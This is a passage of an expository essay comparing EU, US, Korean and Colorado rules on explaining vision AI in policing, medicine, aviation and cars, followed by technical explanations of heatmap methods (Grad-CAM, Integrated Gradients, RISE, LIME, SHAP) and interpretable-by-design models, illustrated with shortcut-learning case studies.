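In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. That draft was not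 a final position, and Parliament must also approve any amendment.

### Police searches

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, covers police work on crime, and each member state has to write the directive into national law. Article 11 requires states to prohibit fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Recital 38 also lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards.

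That recital resembles recital 71 of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice used in the Dun & Bradstreet case to interpret Article 15(1)(h). But the directive's article on access to data has no equivalent of that provision's phrase "the logic involved". A suspect would have to base a right to an explanation on Article 11 or on the national law that implements it. States may also restrict access to data to protect an investigation. The right is therefore weaker against the police than against a phone company, although the possible harm is much greater.

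Article 11 does not usually apply to a face search, because an officer reviews the candidates before anyone makes an arrest. It could still apply if the review were a formality. A rule that requires only that a human take part does not ensure that the human checks anything.

Suspects may find more help in the right to an effective remedy. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about screening air passengers, the Court of Justice warned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could deprive passengers of an effective way to challenge the result in court. The judgment concerned travel records under a different directive, so it does not settle what police must disclose about a face search. A defence lawyer could still make the same argument when police cannot explain a match.

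### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) has applied since 26 May 2021. A manufacturer must define what its software is for, evaluate it clinically and show that it performs reliably in that use. The instructions must describe the software's performance and remaining risks, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it after sale. Software that supports diagnosis generally needs an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation designated by a member state to check devices. The European Commission (2025) counted 51 such bodies for medical devices and 19 for laboratory tests.

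The MDR does not require software to explain a diagnosis. But if a manufacturer adds a heatmap, it becomes part of the device, and the manufacturer has to reduce the risk that it misleads users. A notified body could reasonably ask for evidence that radiologists understand what the colours mean.

From August 2028, the AI Act would add its own requirements on interpreting outputs and human oversight. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed removing most of this direct overlap by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where cars and aircraft already are. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the proposal as part of a broader effort to simplify the device rules after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. If the proposal passes, the AI Act's transparency and oversight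 requirements will apply to makers of scan-reading software only through rules that the Commission writes under the MDR.

Manufacturers argue that patients would lose no protection. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, published by the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of a company whose software looks for cancer in tissue samples. The company must already show clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association believes a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check, because the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device.

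This is a good argument against testing the same software twice. It is less convincing on oversight, because none of the duties in the example concerns whether a pathologist can interpret a particular output. A device can be very accurate on average and still give its user no way to recognise its errors. Patients also have an interest in how the hospital supervises the device. The AI Act requires deployers, such as the hospital, to assign competent overseers, but the MDR mainly addresses manufacturers and has no close equivalent.

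The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on 3 December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in mandatory testing, and manufacturers have one in avoiding it. Exemptions and fewer checks are also separate issues, because more frequent inspections would not make an output easier to interpret unless inspectors had a requirement on interpretation to check.

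Parliament had already tried to make the move through the separate amendment of the AI Act. On 26 March 2026 it adopted the amendments in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that these would have shifted every law in Section A to Section B. Member states wanted medical devices to remain under both the AI Act and the device rules, and MedTech Europe reports that their position prevailed in the deal reached in May. The association then called the revision of the device rules the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, also expected that revision to become the main forum for the dispute.

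The proposal has since advanced in both Parliament and the Council. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's text as largely retaining the Commission's proposal, and the TÜV-Verband's complaint about exemptions suggests that the change to the AI Act survived. The member states' health ministers reached their own political agreement on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). That article does not mention AI, and the ministers' governments had resisted the change to the AI Act in the spring. Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, 2025), so medical devices stay in Section A until the two agree on a text that moves them.

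If they do so before August 2028, the AI Act's duties on interpretation may never apply directly to most software that reads scans.

### Medical software in the United States

In the United States, explaining its recommendations can help medical software avoid regulation as a device, but not if the software analyses images. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain tools that support clinical decisions are not medical devices, so they do not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that recommends a drug based on a patient's age and kidney function, and cites the guideline it follows, might qualify.

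Another condition is that the tool must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. All the conditions must be met, so a pneumonia detector that reads X-rays remains a device however good its explanations are, even if the model is interpretable by design. Congress based this condition on the type of input, so a manufacturer cannot gain the exemption by arguing that a radiologist can check the software against the X-ray.

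Manufacturers of image-analysing software must satisfy the FDA, which concentrates on performance and on information for users. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published joint, non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limits, but include information about its logic only "when available".

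The FDA followed with draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its training data, report performance for relevant patient groups, and test whether users understand the information they receive. It also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs. FDA guidance sets out the agency's current thinking and does not bind manufacturers, even when final.

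The binding rules for particular types of device come closer to requiring evidence that a human overseer benefits. The FDA attaches "special controls" to many moderate-risk devices. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, characterises lesions that may be cancer, or both detects and diagnoses disease, these controls require tests of whether the device improves readers' performance. Manufacturers usually meet them with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same kind of images with and without the aid.

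The FDA treats triage software differently, which moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. The special controls for this software require evidence that it detects the right cases and triages them effectively, but not that it makes radiologists more accurate, since the radiologist is supposed to read the scan as usual.

A reader study is much stronger evidence of a benefit than the presence of an overlay. But it normally tests the whole product, so readers may attribute an improvement partly to the heatmap when it came entirely from the score. To find out what the heatmap adds, researchers would need a third condition in which clinicians saw the score alone. They would also need enough cases in which the software was wrong, because performance can improve on average even when the aid misleads clinicians about some patients.

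### Aircraft and cars

Aviation distinguishes most explicitly between explanations for different audiences. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out the distinction in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how a model behaves and why it failed, and they have time to study it. A pilot needs a much shorter explanation. EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for giving the user understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, in the right amount of detail and at the right time.

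One example EASA has studied is a camera system that finds the runway and guides a landing. Engineers might examine thousands of heatmaps to check whether the network relies on runway markings or on something that tends to be near them. A pilot a minute from touchdown could hardly use a heatmap, and would find it more useful to be warned that the system has low confidence in its position estimate while there is still time to abandon the landing.

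The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal contains detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA planned a further proposal to apply those specifications in particular fields of aviation. Requirements like the AI Act's can reach aircraft through such rules. The agreement in the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the EU's main aviation regulation.

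Vehicle approval rules require measured performance rather than explanations. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has needed emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists. In the approval test for pedestrians under UN Regulation 152, a child-sized dummy crosses the car's path at 5 km/h, and the car must brake as the regulation prescribes. The examiner does not need to know which pixels led the software to recognise the dummy, and the driver receives a warning without reasons.

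For fully automated vehicles, EU rules from 2022 also require a safety-management system, tests in a range of traffic scenarios, data recording and reports on incidents in use. The recorded data can help investigators reconstruct what the car detected before a crash, but it may not explain why the network missed someone.

One practical reason for the difference between cars and aircraft is that a driver has a second or less to react when a pedestrian steps out, too little time to assess an explanation. Relying on tests leaves gaps, however, because a dummy on a dry track represents few of the people and conditions a car will meet.

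### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, creates a general duty to explain that covers medicine, policing and transport. The Act places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices, biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests, and systems that operate transport, if they can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Operators must plan how to explain a system's final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train it.

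Operators have to provide these explanations only as far as is technically feasible. The Act's statement of principles also says that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation within technical and reasonable limits. For a vision model, much depends on who decides what is feasible. An operator can always compute a heatmap, so a regulator might regard an explanation as feasible even if nobody can show that the map is faithful. An operator might argue that no faithful explanation of a neural network is feasible, so it owes only a general description. The Court of Justice was stricter with companies in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where it did not accept complexity as an excuse. The Korean government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

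Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024. If a decision about a job, a loan or health care, for example, went against someone, the deployer would have had to tell them the principal reasons, how the system contributed and what data it used. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and they appear to have replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one on automated decisions that starts in January 2027. The 2024 law would have done little for patients because it exempted FDA-approved technology and many recommendations that took effect only if a health professional acted on them.

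### The rules side by side

| Setting | Rule | Who is owed what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated decision based on a face | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The person: an explanation of the procedure actually applied and its result | In force; change to Article 22 proposed, but absent from a draft by member states |
| Police face search in the EU | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 and recital 38 | The suspect: human intervention in fully automated decisions; an explanation only in the recital | In force through national laws |
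| Scan-reading software in the EU | Medical Devices Regulation | Notified body: clinical evidence. Clinician: instructions and performance information | In force; revision under negotiation |
| Scan-reading software in the US | FDA rules and guidance | FDA: measured performance, with evidence of better reading for some devices. Clinician: information about the system | Device rules in force; guidance not binding |
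| Vision systems in aircraft | EASA concept paper and NPA 2025-07 | Engineers and investigators: detailed explanations. Pilot: brief, timely ones | Guidance published; rules proposed in November 2025 |
| Pedestrian detection in cars | EU and UN vehicle-approval rules | Approval authority: test results. Driver: a warning | In force |
| High-impact AI in South Korea | AI Basic Act | Affected person: the result and main criteria explained, as far as feasible | In force since January 2026; grace period for fines |
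| Automated decisions in Colorado | 2024 AI law | Affected person: the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision | Postponed, then apparently replaced by a law starting in January 2027 |

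## The case for heatmaps as a safeguard

Supporters of heatmaps point out that a company can add them to an already tested pneumonia detector without changing the network, so its scores stay the same and the accuracy tests remain valid. An earlier technique, Class Activation Mapping, worked only on networks with a particular structure. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that rebuilding a standard network to fit it raised the error rate on everyday photos by about 3 percentage points. Their own method explained the original network without reducing its accuracy.

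Heatmaps are also supposed to help the person using the system. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes how users may be able to adjust their trust in a system if they can see which area of an image it relied on. For example, a radiographer who sees that the heatmap highlights a bandage instead of the bone has a reason to doubt the result.

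Studies provide reasonable evidence that clinicians welcome explanations. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which 37 used attribution methods and 20 used Grad-CAM. Of the 22 studies that measured usefulness in practice, 20 had positive results, as did 25 of the 33 that measured understanding. These figures cover all kinds of explanation, and about two thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong outputs.

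### The plain gradient

A gradient measures how much an output would change if one input changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make the simplest kind of heatmap. The software runs the image through the network to get a score for one category, then works backwards through the layers, as it does in training, to find the gradient for every pixel:

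$$M_{ij}=\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for category $c$, $I_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is the heatmap's value at that pixel. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a high value indicates that the score is sensitive to the pixel, but not whether brightening it would raise or lower the score.

Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass, which gives a cleaner picture. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" looked almost the same on a photo of both animals.

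### Grad-CAM

Instead of the pixels, Grad-CAM uses the grids in one of the network's last layers, known as feature maps. It gives every feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over all the cells in that map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $y^c$ is the score for category $c$ before the network converts it to a probability, $A^k$ is feature map number $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

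$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\right)$$

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with 2 by 2 cells. $A^1$ has a 2 in the top left, $A^2$ has a 3 in the bottom right, and all other cells are 0. The weights are 0.5 and −0.2.

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.6\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

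The heatmap keeps the 1 in the top left and deletes the −0.6. If $A^1$ responded to cloudy patches and $A^2$ to clear lung, a radiologist would see the cloudy patch that raised the pneumonia score but not the clear area that lowered it.

Selvaraju and colleagues took this step because keeping negative areas made the maps worse at locating objects in everyday photos, where those areas usually belong to another object, such as the dog when the question is about the cat. That is a good reason for photos but a weaker one for a scan, where evidence against a disease is part of the diagnosis. Reversing the sign of the gradients recovers this evidence. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and the new map shows 0.6 in the bottom right and zero elsewhere. A product could display both maps.

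Grad-CAM is also imprecise. The network that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia ends in grids of 7 by 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. On an X-ray showing an area 35 cm across, that is a 5 cm square. To lay the grid over the image, software enlarges it and blends neighbouring cells. The resulting heatmap is smooth and seems to have an exact centre, but it contains no more detail than the original 49 numbers and cannot pinpoint a 1 cm nodule. A cell's value can also depend on pixels well outside its square, because every layer combines neighbouring cells from the layer before.

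### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be zero even when an input made a large difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one input, $x$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and brightening it in small steps until it becomes the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness:

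$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, $x$ the real image, $x'$ the baseline and $\alpha$ the fraction of the way from one to the other. In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. This holds in general, so the pixel scores always add up to the change in output:

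$$\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

If a black image had a pneumonia score of 0.02 and a patient's X-ray had 0.90, the pixel scores would add up to 0.88. Negative scores, which mark evidence against a finding, count towards the total. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and coloured positive pixels green and negative ones red. The coloured pixels lay on retinal lesions, green around the edges and red inside.

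The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black does not change along the path, so its score is zero. Air is normally black on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung leaves a dark space, so a black baseline tends to give low scores to the sign a doctor would look for.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides the network's score among the input pixels, working backwards from the output one layer at a time.

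### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the score changes. They don't need access to the network's internals, so a hospital could use them on software it had bought, provided the software outputs its score.

The simplest heatmap method is occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to find out which parts of a scene mattered to a classifier. The software covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the model again, records how far the score falls, and moves the square along. A fall from 0.90 to 0.40 suggests the patch was important. But if either of two patches is enough to produce the high score, covering one at a time doesn't lower it, so both look irrelevant.

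RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, covers many areas at once. It switches the cells of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid into a soft-edged mask, shifts it slightly and darkens the image wherever the mask is off. After thousands of masks, each pixel gets a value:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

RISE scores each pixel $\lambda$ by averaging the model's score $f(I\odot M)$ over random masks $M$ that leave that pixel of the image $I$ visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as the mean prediction when the pixel is included. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a photo of sheep in which a network had detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, perhaps because the training photos contained few black sheep.

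LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and greys out random sets of them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's score for each altered image by adding up the weights of the visible patches. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who devised LIME, acknowledge in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that some behaviour doesn't fit this format. For example, if a model labels photos "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no patch is responsible.

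SHAP shares out the score using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the share of region $i$ as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all regions and $S$ is any group of them without $i$. The part in square brackets is how much the score rises when region $i$ joins the group, and the fraction makes every order of adding regions count equally.

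Suppose a model scores an X-ray at 0.1 with regions A and B both hidden, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.1 with only B visible and 0.9 with both visible. A adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.8 if it is revealed after B, so its share is the average, 0.6. B adds nothing if it is revealed first and 0.4 if it is revealed after A, so its share is 0.2. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.8. Occlusion would have given A 0.8 and B 0.4, a total of 1.2, which is more than the full rise.

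With 49 regions there are about 560 trillion combinations, so software tests only a sample. Lundberg and Lee proved that a formula like LIME's produces Shapley values if it weights the altered images in a particular way. Their Kernel SHAP method uses this result to get good estimates from fewer runs.

| Method | Needs the network's internals? | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | One forward and one backward pass |
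| Grad-CAM | Yes | One forward and part of a backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Occlusion | No | 441 runs for a 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image |
| RISE | No | 4,000 to 8,000 runs |
| LIME | No | About 10 minutes for a large network in 2016 |
| Kernel SHAP | No | Depends on the size of the sample |

Even thousands of runs are feasible for an audit, but the quick methods are more practical for a clinician waiting for a result. This may be one reason Grad-CAM is so common in medical imaging.

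### Face matchers and object detectors

A face matcher has no category score to explain, only the similarity between two feature vectors, $u$ and $v$. A common formula for it is

$$s=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

An attribution method can treat the similarity $s$ as the score to explain. The analyst holds one photo fixed, computes a heatmap for the other, and then swaps them to get a second heatmap. Grad-CAM can do this because it works for any output that has a gradient, as Selvaraju and colleagues note. RISE needs only the value of $s$, so it can cover parts of the suspect's photo and record how the similarity to the database photo changes. Police rarely have access to the internals of a vendor's network, so RISE may be their only option. The analyst should cover parts of the face after the software has found and aligned it, because covering an eye earlier may stop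 the software from finding a face.

Grad-CAM discards negative evidence, which matters more in face search than on an X-ray. It would show an officer where two faces are alike and leave out the areas that lowered the score. Because face search selects lookalikes, the officer needs to see the differences, so a map of the negative evidence would be more useful.

An object detector returns many boxes, so the analyst first has to choose one, such as "pedestrian, 0.87". Gradient methods can then explain that box's confidence score. RISE covers parts of the image, which can make the chosen box move or disappear, although *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, describes RISE as suitable for any vision model. D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, compares the original box with every box the detector returns for the covered image. It scores the covered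 image by its closest match to the original box, based on how much the two boxes overlap and how similar their category scores are.

This procedure explains a box that the detector has drawn. If a car's software missed a pedestrian, there is no box to explain, so an investigator has to mark the pedestrian's location by hand and ask what kept the pedestrian score low there.

### What heatmaps have uncovered

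The best-known discovery comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined an older type of image classifier that performed well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare classifiers. For some horse photos, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag that gave the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag.

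The researchers checked this by editing the photos. When they cut out the tag, the classifier became much less likely to recognise the horse. When they pasted one onto a photo of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same photos, and that network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. Accuracy tests had not exposed the shortcut, because the test photos came from the same collection and had the same tags.

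Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software to group similar ones across a whole dataset. It exposed a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting the maps themselves. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the strips added to the edges of a photo to make it square, which were mostly plain blue in aeroplane photos.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to correct a bias. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using photos from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training photos, accuracy on new photos rose from 82% to 90%.

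In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, using positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

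Other teams found similar problems. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a COVID-19 prototype whose Grad-CAM map highlighted the letter "R" on an X-ray. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but more detailed gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. A team that relied on Grad-CAM could have missed these objects and markings.

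Heatmaps contributed less to the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, which relied mainly on the drop in accuracy at another hospital. The heatmaps did reveal the metal token, but only in the separate network that recognised hospitals, and the researchers had to adjust them to bring out the strongest regions.

The same researchers found another shortcut without using heatmaps. A network could distinguish without error between portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and those taken in its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two places used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

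### Developers, auditors and the overseer with one case

All of these discoveries came from researchers who had many images and could run experiments. When a heatmap led them to suspect a problem, they could test for it by removing a tag or swapping a marker, then retrain the model or decide not to release it. These cases are strong evidence that heatmaps are useful to developers and auditors.

DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models on patients. They argue that testing in new hospitals is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from other hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both the training hospitals and the new ones, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

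Heatmaps can also help people decide whether to trust a model before its release. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change, but probably not most of it.

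A radiologist overseeing a model's reading of one X-ray cannot swap the image's markers or compare its heatmap with thousands of others, and has to diagnose the patient even if the model is unreliable. Supporters of heatmaps can fairly reply that some warning signs are clear without an experiment, such as a heatmap that highlights a metal token and nothing over the lungs.

A heatmap can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut is separate from the medically relevant part of the image. A chest drain lies over the chest, so a map that highlights it can look medically sensible. Reversed colours affect the whole image, so they have no specific location to highlight. Missed disease is even harder to catch, because Grad-CAM highlights what raised the score, and a tumour that the network failed to detect may not have raised it. Trials are needed to test whether clinicians notice the warnings that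 do appear.

However, overseers see many cases over time. A radiologist who notices that heatmaps keep highlighting the same corner of the image can report it, and the manufacturer can then check whether the score changes when the marker is removed. Heatmaps could therefore help expose a faulty model even if they rarely resolve an individual case, provided that the hospital collects such reports and someone follows them up.

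## The case for models built to be interpretable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument against explaining opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. When a decision could seriously harm someone, she wants developers to build a model that people can understand, rather than build a black box and explain it afterwards.

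An explanation that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. A user who cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong has little reason to trust it in any given case.

This argument works best against explanations that are themselves small models, such as the formula that LIME fits. A heatmap makes no predictions that could differ from the model's. A plain gradient, for example, gives the exact sensitivity of the score to each pixel. Rudin objects that heatmaps leave out too much. Her example is a photo of a dog whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Similarly, a radiologist looking at a heatmap over the lower lung has to guess whether the network responded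 to a cloudy patch, a rib or a tube.

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a team that included Rudin, built a network called ProtoPNet that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. They tested it on photos of 200 bird species. An ordinary network first turns the photo into a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, which are lists of the same length. The photo's similarity to prototype $p_j$ is

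$$s_j=\max_z\,\log\left(\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $z$ runs over the 49 cells, and only the best-matching cell counts. The term $\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the two lists, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

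During training, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a real photo of the same species, so it can show the prototype as a piece of that photo. The score for species $c$ is then a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j$$

A prototype-based model compared a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker with stored image parts, called prototypes, and gave it similarity scores of 6.499 for a head and 4.392 for a wing. If both scores have a weight of 1, as at the start of training, together they add 10.891 to the total for that species. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, explains that researchers consider them inherently interpretable partly because this last step is simple and uses only the prototypes. A medical version could show a radiologist the shadow on a scan beside a similar one from an earlier patient with confirmed cancer.

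### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts named features first and computes the label from them alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one on knee X-rays. Their model predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then grades arthritis severity from those ten values.

This lets a clinician correct the model. Suppose a simplified version multiplies each feature's score by a weight and reports severe arthritis if the total exceeds 2.5:

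| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bone spur | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Calcification | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 3.1 (severe) | 1.9 (not severe) |

The radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0. This lowers the total from 3.1 to 1.9 and changes the label. A heatmap might have highlighted the same spot, but it would have given the radiologist no score to correct.

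Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten features reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But when training gave the final grade too much priority over the features, corrections slightly increased the error.

Using concepts can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. In another experiment, the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. A standard network got 62.7% of the test photos wrong. A concept bottleneck's error rate was lower but still very high, at 48.2%. Many species share a feature such as wing colour, so that feature appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes any one background less useful for predicting it.

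### Patch-based networks

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced BagNet, which examines small patches of an image separately. It gives each patch a score $e_c$ for every category $c$ and averages the scores over all $N$ patches:

$$\text{score}_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_c(\text{patch}_i)$$

The model calculates its output from these patch scores, so a heatmap of them shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Unlike in Grad-CAM, pixels outside a patch cannot affect its score.

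BagNet ignores how the patches fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photo of a bicycle. Even so, with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet's top five guesses included the correct category for 87.6% of photos in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images. The patches also showed that BagNet often took a shortcut, recognising the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

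A deep network still computes the score of each patch, and nobody can follow how it does so. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this by using "interpretability" only for how the model combines evidence from the patches.

### What likeness to a prototype means

Rudin describes a prototype network's explanations as "the actual computations of the model". That is true of the weighted sum of similarities, but the network measures each similarity by comparing lists of numbers, not what a person sees. Brendel and Bethge object that two images can have similar lists without sharing any feature a person would recognise. A network might match shadows in two scans because both scans came from the same type of scanner, while the radiologist assumes it matched the shadows' shape.

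Chen and colleagues found that the image patches closest to each prototype generally showed the same body part, mostly from the same species. Prototypes that matched a mixture of species usually showed background, and the software could remove them automatically. These results are reassuring for bird images, but they mainly show that the matches are plausible, not whether colour, shape or something else produced them.

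*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a fix, a second method that explains the prototypes after training. This reintroduces post hoc explanation, but only for one step instead of the whole network.

### Hidden information in concept scores

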